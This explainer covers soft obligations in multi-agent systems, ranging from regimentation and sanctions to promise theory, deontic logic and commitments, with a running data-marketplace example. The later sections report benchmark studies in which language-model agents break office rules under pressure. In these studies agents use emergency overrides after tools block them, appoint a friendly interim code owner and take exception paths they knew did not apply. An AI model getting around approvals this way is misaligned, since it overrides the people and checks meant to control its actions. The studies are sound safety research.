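# Soft obligations among autonomous agents: rules backed by the loss of future dealings

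## What is an obligation in a system of independent agents?

An obligation in a system of independent agents is a rule about what an agent ought to do, which the agent can still break. The agents may be people, firms or computer programs. Computer scientists began to study such obligations when programs with different owners started to trade and negotiate with one another, because a programmer cannot correct the behaviour of someone else's program. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) asks how the system as a whole can work efficiently while each member keeps its autonomy.

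One answer is a soft obligation, which is a rule that agents can break. It relies on other agents to stop dealing with the rule-breaker, or to deal with it on worse terms.

### Agents and the people behind them

In computer science, an agent is a program that pursues goals, exchanges messages with other agents and acts on its surroundings. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes agents from the tools they use, with a vaccination campaign as the example. A robotic arm that fetches doses from a cold store is a tool, and a policy can specify who may operate it. The programs that act for patients and medical staff are agents, with their own preferences about what to do.

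An *autonomous agent*, in the broad sense relevant to obligations, is a program, person or organisation whose behaviour no outsider can fully determine. Outsiders may advise, pay or threaten it, but the agent makes the final choice.

Most software agents act on behalf of a person or organisation, called the agent's *principal*. *Regulated MAS* (multi-agent systems), by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, compares this relation to the one between a business owner and the accountant who prepares the firm's government filing. The owner is responsible for the filing unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy. Likewise, when a trading program breaks a rule of its marketplace, its principal bears the consequences. This matters for any scheme of penalties because a program may have nothing to lose, while its principal has money and a reputation.

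An *open system* is one that agents with different builders and owners can enter and leave. The web is an example, and Kampik and colleagues note that nobody can exercise central control over the agents there. A warehouse whose robots all run one company's code is not an open system, since the company can rewrite the code of any robot that misbehaves. According to Noriega and colleagues, the designer of an open system has to expect agents with conflicting goals and inaccessible decision-making, and some of these agents will be malicious or incompetent. Fornara and Colombetti (2008), in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, conclude that nobody can take an agent's compliance for granted.

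### Norms and obligations

A *norm* is a standard of behaviour that sets out what agents ought to do, ought not to do or may do. Scholars have not agreed on a more exact definition. In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) think complete agreement is impossible, because many disciplines use the word in their own ways and people use it loosely in everyday speech. Boella and colleagues start from a dictionary definition of a norm as "a principle of right action binding upon the members of a group". In *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues require only two parties, one of whom expects something of the other. For example, Alice expects Bob to switch off the office heater when he leaves, and holds him to account if he does not. Their definition suits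 trade between strangers, who expect things of each other but may not belong to a common group.

Norms also differ in where they come from. An authority can issue them, as the operator of a marketplace does in its terms of use. They can grow out of shared beliefs about how people handle a situation. A buyer and a seller can also write their own into a contract.

Logicians call the vocabulary of ought, ought not and may *deontic*. Its basic terms are obligation, prohibition and permission, and each can be defined in terms of the others. According to Logrippo (2007), in *Normative Systems*, an act is obligatory when omitting it is forbidden, that is, not permitted.

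An online marketplace might have a rule that a software agent selling a data set must deliver it within 24 hours of payment. Andrighetto and colleagues borrow a general form for such rules from Tuomela and Bonnevier-Tuomela: an individual of a certain kind, in a certain group, ought to perform a certain task in a certain situation. In this example, the individual is a seller, the group is the marketplace, the task is delivery within 24 hours, and the situation is that a buyer has paid.

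Noriega and colleagues remark that obligations very often carry a deadline. Without one, the data seller could answer every complaint by saying that the file was on its way. An obligation is also owed to someone. Singh (2025), in *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, a university course, contrasts directed obligations, which one party owes to another, with the traditional logical formula "it is obligatory that", which refers to no agent. The data seller owes the file to the buyer who paid, so that buyer has a grievance if it never arrives.

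### Regimentation and regulation

A rule that nobody could break would hardly be a norm. Noriega and colleagues liken it to a physical law such as the conservation of energy. In 1993 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot distinguished *regimentation*, which means building a system so that agents cannot break a rule, from *regulation*, which means leaving the rule breakable and giving agents reasons to keep it. The field has used this distinction ever since.

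A bank can use both regimentation and regulation. It regiments withdrawals if its software refuses any that would take an account below zero. The customer also ought not to write a cheque for more than the balance, but the bank can't prevent this. It can only regulate it, for instance by charging a fee for a cheque that bounces. Noriega and colleagues, who give both examples, trace the difference to what lies inside the computer system. The balance is an entry in the bank's own records, and the bank's software controls every change to it, whereas writing a cheque is an act in the outside world.

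Nardin and colleagues, following the computer scientist Naftaly Minsky, describe two ways to regiment agents. The system can intercept messages that an agent tries to send, or it can control the agent's internal states so that the agent never tries to send them. The first requires control of the channel between agents, and the second requires access to the agent's program, which in an open system belongs to somebody else.

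Programmers are so used to regimentation that they may not notice they have chosen it. For example, when an administrator forbids traffic from a certain address, the firewall (the filter between a network and the outside) drops everything from that address. Logrippo observes that in computing, calling a behaviour forbidden simply means that it will not take place. Boella and colleagues quote a 1993 complaint by the computer scientists Meyer and Wieringa that specifications often just rule out illegal behaviour, although it is very important to specify what should happen if the behaviour occurs anyway.

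Blocks also suit rules that forbid an act better than rules that require one. Andrighetto and colleagues give the case of a railway platform behind a door that opens only to a valid ticket. Such a door can keep a passenger without a ticket from reaching the train, but it cannot make a person do something. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, mention the library rule that borrowers return a book within two weeks, which no library can regiment. The same rule can be written as a prohibition on keeping the book, but a barrier still has no act to stop when a borrower leaves the book on a shelf at home.

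Even where a violation can be blocked, blocking it may not be the better choice. Grossi and colleagues report a common assumption that regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient, though they add that researchers rarely study such assumptions formally. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the harm inflexibility can do. A robot guide dog should obey its user, but it does well to disobey an order to go forward on a green light when a car is running the red. A driverless taxi may have good reason to speed with a passenger in a medical emergency. A device that held the taxi to the speed limit would prevent this justified speeding as well as reckless speeding.

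### Sanctions and soft obligations

Regulation depends on giving agents reasons to comply, usually through sanctions. A *sanction* is a reaction to a breach, or to compliance, that is meant to influence later behaviour. Nardin and colleagues count rewards as well as penalties, so thanks and praise are also sanctions.

They illustrate the range of reactions with a small electricity market. An energy provider fails, leaving a broker unable to supply its customers. The customers may sue the broker, tell others about the failure, switch to another broker, or do nothing because the outage was short. In another episode, three neighbours pool the output of their solar panels because the broker pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to anyone who supplies at least 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month and only 2 cents to smaller suppliers. One of them, Mary, has neglected the manufacturer's advice on servicing. Her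 panel breaks down, and the pool misses the threshold. Her partners may demand compensation, trust her less, warn others against her, or forgive her because she has a history of being conscientious. The norm itself does not determine which reaction follows.

The customers can switch to another broker without a court to hear a lawsuit or an authority to collect a fine, because they change only their own plans. Nardin and colleagues call this indirect sanctioning. Agents use what they know of past behaviour to decide whom to deal with, and an agent that behaved badly later loses business. This works only when there is another suitable partner. In the same market, the broker would prefer to leave the provider that let it down, but no other provider in the region can supply enough energy, so the broker has to fall back on its contract.

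A *soft obligation* is a rule that an agent can break, but breaking it has consequences, mainly fewer or worse dealings with others afterwards. Andrighetto and colleagues give the example of a warning to a buyer who may not pay: "you will never get a product from me anymore". The word "soft" describes how the rule gets its force, not the size of the penalty, since a trader who loses every customer suffers more than one who pays a small fine.

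"Soft obligations" describes an approach and is not a settled technical term. Boella and colleagues call norms in general soft constraints, because agents can break them and the system then has to respond. *A semantics for obligations* (2008), a paper in logic, uses "soft obligations" differently, to mean obligations that have exceptions, just as "birds fly" is generally true although penguins do not. A library makes this kind of exception when it excuses a borrower who is in hospital, whereas a borrower who simply keeps the book has broken a rule that still applied. International lawyers commonly use "soft law" for texts that urge states to do something without legally binding them.

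### One rule in three forms

The data seller earns $2 from an honest sale and $10 if it takes the payment and delivers nothing. The rule requiring delivery can be a command, a technical block or a warning about losing future business.

The command reads: *The seller must deliver the data set within 24 hours of payment.* This states the duty exactly but doesn't change the seller's incentives, because the seller can still keep the $10 without delivering. A seller whose programmers made it follow marketplace rules will deliver, but another may not, and the buyer cannot tell which kind it has paid until the 24 hours are up.

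The technical block is part of the payment system. *The marketplace holds the buyer's money and passes it on only when the data set has arrived.* The seller can still fail to deliver, as the library borrower can still fail to return the book, but a seller that doesn't deliver can't get the $10. This works only if the marketplace controls the payment and its software can tell a proper data set from a file of random numbers. Traders who find each other without a marketplace, as Noriega and colleagues recall people doing on Usenet discussion boards before the web, may have nobody to hold the money.

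The warning reads: *If the seller takes a payment and does not deliver within 24 hours, buyers will stop buying from it.* Unlike the command, which concerned the seller's conduct, the warning describes what buyers will do, and they can carry it out without any power over the seller. It therefore fits promise theory, a way of modelling cooperation. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) states the theory's basic tenet that no agent may promise anything on behalf of another.

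The threat of lost business works only if buyers learn of the breach and have another seller to turn to, and if the seller cares about future sales. Noriega and colleagues accordingly list repetition among the conditions that make a regulated system useful, and see no need to regulate one-time encounters. That seems right for a rule that rests on future business, although a buyer in a one-off sale needs more protection than a regular customer. A seller that expects many more customers has a reason to deliver, but it may still read the warning, decide that the $10 is worth more to it, and keep the money.

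## Why can a designer not simply make the agents obey?

The operator of the data marketplace would rather have sellers that always deliver than ones that weigh delivery against $10. If the operator had written the sellers' programs, it could have made them always deliver. But in an open system other people wrote them, and researchers give several reasons, some stronger than others, why commanding the sellers to deliver cannot make up for the operator's lack of control over their programs.

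### Programs that belong to someone else

An outsider cannot access an agent's inner workings. In *An Approach to Understanding Policy Based on Autonomy and Voluntary Cooperation*, Burgess (2005) makes it an axiom that no agent can force another to accept information, change its state or behave differently. Burgess has in mind privately owned devices that people carry around a shopping mall, and notes that if one device tried to alter another, this might count as an attack.

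The axiom reflects who owns what, not some mystery inside programs. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports that researchers who can read a language model's internal states can forecast some of its unauthorised actions. To do this, they need the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and a marketplace doesn't have a visiting seller's weights. It can watch what the seller does, but *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, April 2026) argues that it can never observe everything. To miss nothing in a signal, a receiver has to sample it at more than twice its highest frequency. If all agents were equally fast, each would have to sample twice as fast as all the others, which is impossible. Even a program that follows fixed rules will therefore look unpredictable to its partners. The argument is weaker for a platform that logs every message.

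The agent's owner may also want something different from what the designer wants. In the slides *An Introduction to Promise Theory*, Burgess (2006) asks whether a designer who expects all the machines in a network to follow one set of rules is also assuming that they share goals. That assumption is fair in a warehouse where one company owns every robot. In the data marketplace, however, the seller's owner gains $8 from each buyer the seller cheats, so the operator is asking the program to act against its owner's interests. This looks like the most durable obstacle, because better technology does not remove it. If the operator could read the seller's code, it would see that the seller was going to cheat, but the owner would be no more willing to change the code. The obstacle disappears only where the owner also wants the rule, as with a common file format, and announcing the rule is then enough.

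### Rules that no agent could keep

Even a willing agent may fail to obey if its rules come from several people. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot in a care facility. The patient's family requires it to leave the room as soon as they come in, and the physician requires it to hold a device as soon as asked. If the family comes in just as the physician asks, the robot cannot obey both.

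The paper expresses such rules in a logic of time. The robot's two rules are *family ⇒ ◯ leave* and *request ⇒ ◯ hold*, where ◯ means "in the next step". An agent receives its rules while it is running, since the designer of an open system cannot know them in advance. At each step, the agent looks for an action that satisfies all the rules and that it would have chosen anyway. If it finds none, it takes any other action that satisfies all the rules. If no action does, it stops.

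An agent complies *weakly* if every step it takes, apart from stopping, satisfies the rules. Every agent that follows the procedure complies weakly with every set of rules, and so does the care robot, which freezes. But a frozen robot has neither left the room nor held the device, so the family and the physician both have reason to complain. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues therefore define *strong* compliance, which requires every step of an endless run to satisfy the rules, with stopping counted as a step.

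They prove that an agent complies strongly exactly when it never reaches a state of conflict. A conflict can arise in three ways:

- The rules require an act that the agent cannot perform.
- One rule requires an act that another forbids.
- The rules require two different acts at the same moment, as they do of the care robot.

According to a companion theorem, a strongly compliant agent exists if and only if the norms are logically consistent with one another and with the model's assumptions about action. So not every agent can strongly comply with every set of norms, however obedient its programmers make it.

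That much is unsurprising, since nobody can obey contradictory orders. The result is more useful for showing exactly where obedience fails, though this depends on the model's assumptions. The agent performs one action per step, so the model excludes a robot that could carry the device out of the room while holding it. The agent also does not look ahead, because the researchers wanted to limit computation. A robot that planned its day might finish with the physician before visiting hours. Planning would prevent some conflicts, but not one that arises without warning. The model also assumes that the agent can always wait, and it leaves out what other agents do.

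Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also identify rules that are safe for every agent. Pure prohibitions are safe, because an agent can obey them all by waiting. Requirements are safe if the agent can always perform the act when the rule applies, and if no two of them ever apply at once. Rules of the form "do this before that" are also safe. For example, a marketplace could require sellers to upload a file before they take payment, and every seller could comply, if necessary by never selling anything. The rule to deliver within 24 hours is not safe, because a court might order the seller to withhold the file.

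Inside one computer, a convention can settle such clashes. Burgess gives the example of a directory that users may change, containing a file they may only read. The two permissions overlap at that file, and a convention such as "the first rule wins" decides between them. But nobody has the standing to impose a convention on a family, a physician and a court. Bergstra and Burgess (2008), in *A static Theory of Promises*, conclude that the agent under the obligations cannot resolve the conflict by itself, because the obligations come from many parties and it would have to negotiate with each of them. This is slightly too strong, because a built-in ranking that puts physicians first would let the robot choose between the rules. It would still break the family's rule, though, and the family never agreed to the ranking.

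### Acts that the platform never sees

Some acts take place where the designer has no controls, like the cheque and the overdue library book in the previous section. A harder case is when one agent gives another access to something on condition that the recipient not share it. In the data marketplace, a seller may want to forbid the buyer to pass the file to a competitor. The marketplace can control the download, but the buyer makes any copies on its own machine. Burgess points out that such a condition concerns a dealing between the buyer and a third party, in which the seller takes no part. The seller can at most get the buyer to promise not to pass the file on.

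This obstacle hardly matters for a rule about bids in an online auction, where every bid goes through the auctioneer's software, but it is decisive for a rule about what people do with information once they have it.

### What promise theory puts in place of commands

Burgess proposed promise theory in 2004 as a way to describe systems in which no one can give orders. It grew out of CFEngine, a program from 1993 that companies use to manage large numbers of computers. Each computer has its own agent, which compares the machine with an agreed description and repairs any difference, instead of waiting for an administrator to send corrections. Burgess regards CFEngine's wide use in data centres as proof that autonomous agents can work on a massive scale. But these companies were managing their own computers, so CFEngine is much weaker evidence that autonomous agents can work when the machines'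 owners disagree.

The theory starts from the promise, which Bergstra and Burgess define as an intention that an agent has made known to at least one other agent. A promise has a maker, a recipient and a body, which describes what the maker will do and how much. The maker does not need a mind; for example, the coloured bands on a resistor can promise 500 ohms to within 5 per cent. Because an agent can promise only for itself, the marketplace can promise to refund buyers but not that the seller will deliver.

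A promise alone changes nothing for the recipient, which has to accept it. Promise theory writes the offer as +b and the acceptance as −b, and treats the acceptance as a second promise, made in the opposite direction. Only what the two have in common can pass between the agents:

b(passed) = b(offered) ∩ b(accepted)

If the seller offers weather records for France and Spain and the buyer's software accepts records for Spain and Italy, only the Spanish records get through.

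Longer chains need more promises than people tend to notice. In an example from Burgess, a database promises to send data to a web server within 5 milliseconds, and the web server promises to send pages to a customer within 10 milliseconds. These two promises are not enough for a service, because the web server has not promised to use the database. It must also accept the database's offer and make its promise to the customer conditional on receiving the data. Writing out all of these promises makes it possible to see which one is missing when the service fails.

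An *imposition* is an attempt to induce behaviour in an agent that has not agreed to it. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* compares it to throwing a ball, without arranging it first, to someone who may not be looking or may not want to catch it. Commands are impositions, but Bergstra and Burgess (2014) argue in *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* that they work in armies because soldiers have already promised to follow their superiors. When a government decides on war, the decision takes effect because the military staff have promised to carry out such decisions and their subordinates have promised to obey the staff.

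*Frequently Asked Questions about Promise Theory*, a page on Burgess's website, states that an imposition has at best an even chance of success within the expected time, while a promise's chance may rise to 100 per cent. It cites no measurements for either figure.

The receiver therefore decides how to act on a message, which Burgess calls the Downstream Principle. It can ignore the message, alter it or act on part of it, whatever the sender's authority. Burgess concludes that a customer whose supplier fails has only its own policy to blame, since it could have arranged a second supplier. This is sensible advice for engineers, because it directs them to the part of the system they control. It would be a poor principle for settling a dispute, and Burgess does separate this causal responsibility from moral blame. The conclusion also assumes that a second supplier exists. Burgess concedes that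 an agent with only one possible supplier has in effect given up its independence.

The 2026 paper applies the theory to chatbots and other AI agents. Burgess describes a prompt, which looks like a command, as a loose constraint on what the user will get, because the model's response is not precisely predictable. The system's configuration already determines what it can offer. A longer prompt may remove some ambiguity without making the outcome certain. Even two agents running on the same model may misunderstand each other, since each interprets a message in its own context. An agent waiting for a person's approval might judge the person too slow to be reliable and turn to another source.

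Burgess does not reject commands entirely, and the same paper calls policy that people impose on machines "the natural choice", because people introduce the machines to help them. This is in tension with its claim that impositions generally fail. The two claims are consistent if those people own the machines and have configured them to accept policy, but the designer of an open marketplace cannot assume that. The designer also cannot rely on the only safeguard that Burgess finds plausible for safety-critical goals, which is to build agents that keep returning to a fixed desired state, as CFEngine's do.

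### The case against obligation

Many philosophers hold that promises are special because they create obligations, and that the obligation captures everything the promise contains. Bergstra and Burgess call this view obligationism and reject it. They defend *restricted non-obligationism*, the position that a large class of promises, though not all, can be understood without the concept of obligation. Their standard exception is a witness who promises a court to tell the truth. The witness's duty arises only through the promise, but nobody could fully understand that promise without the idea of duty. The 2014 paper adds that some obligations that seem to come from promises are themselves combinations of promises.

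Part of their case is about words. "I promise that I fed your cat" concerns the past, so it doesn't oblige the speaker to do anything. The practical part, which matters more to a designer, is that a lawgiver who announces an obligation cannot know whether an agent has accepted it. They argue that the lawgiver would do better to obtain a promise from the agent, which is a definite event with a known maker. Others can compare the promise with what happens next and adjust their trust. An agent that finds two of its promises in conflict also has the information and control to resolve the conflict, which the care robot lacked.

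But promises can conflict or deceive. Bergstra and Burgess write that promises cannot be inconsistent, then qualify this by saying that the maker of the promises is in a position to check them. A car park can still promise 10 spaces to 20 drivers. A promise also doesn't show a lawgiver whether the agent intends to keep it, and the paper discusses deceptive promises at length.

A larger difficulty concerns agents that have promised nothing. A program that never made a promise breaks none by flooding the marketplace with junk messages, yet the other users have a complaint. An obligation can cover such a program, at least in principle. A system of promises has to make entry conditional on a promise to behave, which works only where somebody controls entry. The paper grants that obligations have a formal standing in law and that promises have no comparable public code. Its argument is persuasive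 as advice about how to get an independent agent to cooperate, but it doesn't show that a community can do without rules for those who never agreed to cooperate.

### Building the rule into the platform

A designer might answer that none of this matters for acts that go through the platform, because the platform can block them without knowing what the agent is thinking or getting its consent. *Concordat* (2026) supports this answer with tests of a language-model customer-service agent that must get an explicit yes before it changes a customer's booking. In the standard version, the agent has both the rule and the tools to make changes. Under pressure, it broke the rule in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku and in 13 of 50 with the older GPT-4.1. In the other version, the software withheld those tools until the customer had agreed, and the agent made no unconfirmed change in any run. The restriction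 had no significant effect on how many tasks the agents completed.

For a rule of this kind, regimentation is plainly better than a warning, but it controls only what the tool does. Although the software can wait for the customer to say yes, it cannot ensure that the agent got that answer by telling the truth.

Working platforms also tend to have emergency overrides. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated organisations whose tools often refused an action without the right approval but had an override for emergencies. The researchers used another model to classify 178 runs in which an agent had broken a rule. The most common route, in 52 runs, was to use the override after the tool had blocked the normal path. In one run, Google's Gemma 4 26B needed approval from the official owner of a piece of code. It used an emergency option to appoint an interim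 owner, choosing a reviewer who had already approved the change. A designer could remove the override, but then agents would have no way to act without approval in a real emergency.

### Training and instructing the agents

The other reply is that modern agents understand language, so their makers can train them to respect rules and their users can tell them which rules apply. *Unfinished-Bench* tests this with 97 office tasks, such as paying a grant or deleting old data, that the agent can complete only by breaking a rule. No colleague is available to grant an exception, so the agent should stop and report. In one version, the user states the rule in the instructions. In another, the same rule appears only in an internal document that the task refers to, and the work tools show that it applies.

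Across 12 open-weight models, agents broke the rule in 4.7 per cent of runs when the user had stated it and in 32.2 per cent when it was in the document. Lee and colleagues then added persistence, in the form of an instruction to see the task through and up to six automatic reminders whenever the agent stopped early. The rates rose to 8.5 and 43.6 per cent. In 98.3 per cent of the document violations under persistence, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool, so the agents had rarely failed to open the document. The most common reason agents gave for overriding a rule was the user's goal, which they cited in 83 per cent of the violations examined under persistence.

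For example, a research grant needed two signatures and had only one. Gemma 4 12B had read this rule in the procedure, but it tried to sign in the name of an authorised colleague, and the tool blocked the attempt. The model stopped, but after the second reminder it used the exception path, even though it noted that this path was only for payments that a bank had returned. When the user had stated the signature rule, the same model did not try to get around it through all six reminders.

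The 4.7 per cent figure is a good result for instruction, much better than the even odds that promise theory gives to an imposition. A promise theorist could plausibly reply that training has already made the model accept its user's instructions, so the command rests on an earlier promise. But if the theorist treats every successful command as evidence of earlier acceptance, no successful command can count against the theory.

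Every task with a rule put the rule in conflict with the goal, so these rates do not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. The study also left out the leading companies' proprietary models. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) included them and recorded a violation in 40 per cent of 2,304 runs. The four best models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, committed violations in 22 to 24 per cent of their runs. Newer models were not always better. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

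Training can do a great deal to make agents obey. With the rule in a document and persistence switched on, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0 per cent of runs, while gpt-oss-120b did so in 89.7 per cent. A company choosing a model for its own staff can act on that difference, but the operator of an open marketplace cannot, because the sellers' owners choose the models and can retrain any that are open.

The effect of the rule's position may matter even more to the operator. A marketplace's terms of use usually reach a visiting agent as a document, while its instructions come from its owner, and these models gave far more weight to the instructions. The operator therefore needs the owner's help. An owner who puts the delivery rule into the seller's instructions can expect most of these models to keep it most of the time. Whether the owner does so depends on what a missed delivery would cost.

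## How is a "must" rewritten as a consequence?

The data seller's owner can work out the loss from a missed delivery only if the rule has a known consequence. The rule "The seller must deliver within 24 hours" has none. Researchers have found several ways to add one, which differ mainly in who must act after a breach.

In *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, Dignum, Morley and colleagues see an obligation as leaving the agent "freedom of choice", with explicit consequences for what it chooses. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, a common design for agents.) In their example, everybody in an office starts work at nine. If this is a rule of conduct, it comes with a punishment, such as losing an hour's pay after being late more than three times. If it is only a custom, nobody punishes a single late start, but someone who always arrives at ten slowly becomes an outcast, and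 colleagues may ignore that person's wishes when they plan meetings.

The pay cut is easier to weigh because employees know its size in advance. A purely calculating agent complies when the probability of getting caught, times the punishment, exceeds what it would lose by complying. Dignum and colleagues add that people usually have another reason to comply, since in a decent society they also think they should meet their obligations. The penalty for breaking a soft obligation is a loss of other people's cooperation, like the outcast's, but the rule specifies it in advance, as with the pay cut.

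### Anderson's reduction

The oldest of these translations comes from logic. In the 1950s, Alan Ross Anderson proposed to define obligation in terms of necessity and a penalty. As Smiley explains in *Relative necessity*, an action is obligatory if omitting it entails the sanction, and forbidden if doing it entails the sanction. With □ for "necessarily", ¬ for "not" and V for the sanction, the definition is:

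O p = □(¬p → V)

For the data seller, this becomes *necessarily, if the file has not arrived within 24 hours of payment, then V*. Anderson also assumed that V is avoidable. If V were inevitable, the definition would make everything obligatory.

If V is an actual penalty, a seller that could cheat without getting caught would have no obligation to deliver, because the penalty would not necessarily follow. Anderson's other reading of V, as *liability* to a sanction, avoids this problem, since a cheat who escapes is still liable. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* points out that this reading may be circular. If "liable to punishment" means that others are permitted to punish, the definition of obligation relies on permission, which is itself a deontic idea.

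Lokhorst (2006), in *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, shows how little V contains. Lokhorst works with its opposite, a constant *e*, and defines an obligation as anything that *e* implies. Logicians have read *e* as "the good thing", "what morality requires" and even "it is not the case that all hell breaks loose". Lokhorst proves that, in a wide range of these systems, *e* is equivalent to the statement that agents have fulfilled all their obligations. The argument is short:

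- If *e* is true, so is everything that *e* implies. Those things are exactly the obligations, so agents have fulfilled them all.
- *e* implies itself, so *e* is one of the obligations. If agents have fulfilled them all, *e* is true.

V therefore means only that somebody has broken some obligation. The reduction is useful for checking a rulebook, for instance to see whether an agent can avoid V. It affects a real seller only if a monitor notices the missing file and a further rule specifies what happens next. V also does not distinguish a file that comes an hour late from one that never comes, or identify the wronged buyer.

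John-Jules Meyer adapted the idea to actions in 1988, which suits programs better. In Meyer's notation, [α]V means that doing α always leads to a violation, so α is forbidden. An obligation to do α is written [−α]V, which means that not doing α always leads to a violation. The data seller's rule is then [−deliver]V. This requires the seller to act, whereas Anderson's version would be satisfied if the buyer got the file from someone else.

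Defining −deliver is difficult. A seller that answers another customer's question first has done something other than deliver, but it may still have 23 hours left to deliver, so the designer has to build the deadline into the action. Meyer's version also covers only the state in which an action ends. A rule about the transfer itself, such as a ban on exposing the file in transit, needs a logic that also covers the intermediate states.

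### What is owed after a breach

Once the 24 hours are up, V is true whether the seller refunds the buyer or keeps the money. To distinguish these cases, a marketplace needs a *contrary-to-duty* rule, a rule for what someone ought to do after a breach. One such rule is that a seller that has not delivered must refund the buyer. Another is that the marketplace must suspend the seller.

These rules are surprisingly hard to express in logic, as Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 with a puzzle about a man who ought to help his neighbours. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, give a version in which one agent has to sanction another. In the data marketplace, it would run:

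1. The seller ought to deliver.
2. If the seller does not deliver, the marketplace ought to suspend it.
3. It ought to be that, if the seller delivers, the marketplace does not suspend it.
4. The seller does not deliver.

Any marketplace might be in this position. But in standard deontic logic, the first and third sentences imply that the marketplace ought not to suspend the seller, and the second and fourth imply that it ought to. The logic does not allow both. Logicians can write the sentences differently to avoid the contradiction, but then one of them is redundant because it follows from another.

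A common repair is to rank outcomes instead of dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The best outcome is delivery without suspension. If the seller does not deliver, suspension ranks above no suspension. The rule "If the seller does not deliver, the marketplace ought to suspend it" then means that, among the outcomes without delivery, the marketplace suspends the seller in the best ones. The ranking can also cover breaches of the contrary-to-duty rules. Pigozzi and van der Torre cite regulations for holiday cottages under which there should be no fence, but if there is one it should be white, and if it isn't white it should be black.

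The drawback of this repair is that the marketplace cannot conclude from the ranking and the seller's failure to deliver alone that it ought now to suspend the seller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians who take this approach often add a principle that the conclusion follows once nobody can change the fact. For the data seller, that happens when the 24 hours run out. Pigozzi and van der Torre also note that the paradox disappears, "in a way", once the logic represents time or directs the duties to different agents. Marketplace software normally records both, so the paradox is probably less of a problem for programmers than for logicians.

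Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos argue in *Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms* that contrary-to-duty rules also give a norm its force. In their view, a norm expresses what somebody else wants and has no direct effect on the agent that is supposed to follow it. In their example, a library wants a book back by week two. The student who borrowed it wants to keep it until week three, but cares most about avoiding a fine.

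Oren and colleagues look for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of plans in which no agent would do better by changing its own plan alone. With only the library's rule, there are two equilibria, and the student returns the book in only one of them. The library cannot fine the student, so it considers obliging a finance agent to fine late borrowers. With this rule added, there is only one equilibrium, in which the student returns the book on time and pays no fine. The threat works only because the finance agent would impose the fine if the book were late.

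### Separate rules for the norm and the sanction

Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, present a programming language, NPL(s), in which norms and sanctions are separate statements that refer to each other. The data seller's rule might look like this:

```
norm n1: paid(B, S, F)
   -> obligation(S, true, delivered(F, B), '24 hours')
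   if unfulfilled: sr1(S) .

sanction-rule sr1(S): not outage(S)
   -> sanction(S, suspension) .
```

When buyer B has paid seller S for file F, S becomes obliged to deliver it to B within 24 hours. The word `true` means the obligation stays in force whatever else happens. If S fails, the software applies the sanction rule, which requires suspension unless S has had an outage. Because the obligation and the sanction are separate statements, a designer can change the penalty or the excuse without changing the obligation.

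The software determines only that a sanction is due, and something else has to apply it. In an example by Yan and colleagues, Alice misses a three-second deadline and incurs a fine. A second norm gives Bob two seconds to collect it. If Bob fails, Bob must be removed from the system, which Yan and colleagues assume the system can do. The chain of rules about who must punish whom has to end somewhere, and here it ends with a penalty that no agent can refuse to apply. A marketplace can impose such a penalty because it controls its own accounts, but traders who meet without a platform have no equivalent.

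The design follows a model of the sanctioning process by Nardin and colleagues, which has five roles:

- A *detector* notices actions that the norms cover.
- An *evaluator* decides whether an action broke a norm and which sanction, if any, is appropriate.
- An *executor* applies the sanction.
- A *controller* checks whether the sanction worked.
- A *legislator* revises the norms and sanctions in the light of the results.

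The process also needs one store for the current rules and another for past sanctions and their effects. An evaluator could use this record to only warn a data seller that had missed one delivery in a thousand, but suspend one that missed deliveries often.

Yan and colleagues tried the language on the control system of a laboratory plant that fills bottles with liquids such as yoghurt. When a valve's agent misjudges the flow, the agent in charge of the filling station can order it to correct its estimate or, after three failures in a row, to start a cleaning procedure. After five failures in a row, the agent that runs the plant stops sending orders to that station and calls for a repair. The researchers did not build the controller or the legislator, had not yet run the system in the real plant, and assumed that executors always obey. Since the agents all belong to one control system, the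 case shows that the language can express such rules but gives no evidence about agents with rival owners.

Sanctions also differ in who applies them and in what the offender loses. Yan and colleagues distinguish enforcement by a single authority, by other agents and by the agent itself, and the model by Nardin and colleagues combines all three. In the data marketplace, the main penalties would be:

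| Who applies the sanction | What the seller loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Central authority | Money | The marketplace fines the seller |
| Central authority | Access | The marketplace suspends the seller's account |
| Other agents | Good opinion | A buyer lowers its rating of the seller |
| Other agents | Future dealings | A buyer places its next order elsewhere |
| The seller itself | Current sales | The seller takes no new orders until it has cleared its backlog |

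Only the fine and the suspension require power over the seller's money or account.

### Commitments to a particular party

Neither V nor the obligation in NPL(s) has a place for the party to whom the seller owes the file. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, makes that party part of the definition. A *social commitment* has the form C(x, y, G, p), in which the debtor x owes it to the creditor y to bring about the condition p. G is the group in which they deal with each other, and it acts as a court of appeal if they disagree. The data seller's rule becomes:

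C(seller, buyer, marketplace, the file arrives within 24 hours of payment)

The seller creates this commitment when it accepts the payment and discharges it when the file arrives. The buyer or the marketplace can release the seller. The duty to deliver can pass to another supplier, and the buyer's claim can pass to another buyer. The seller can also cancel, subject to the group's policies.

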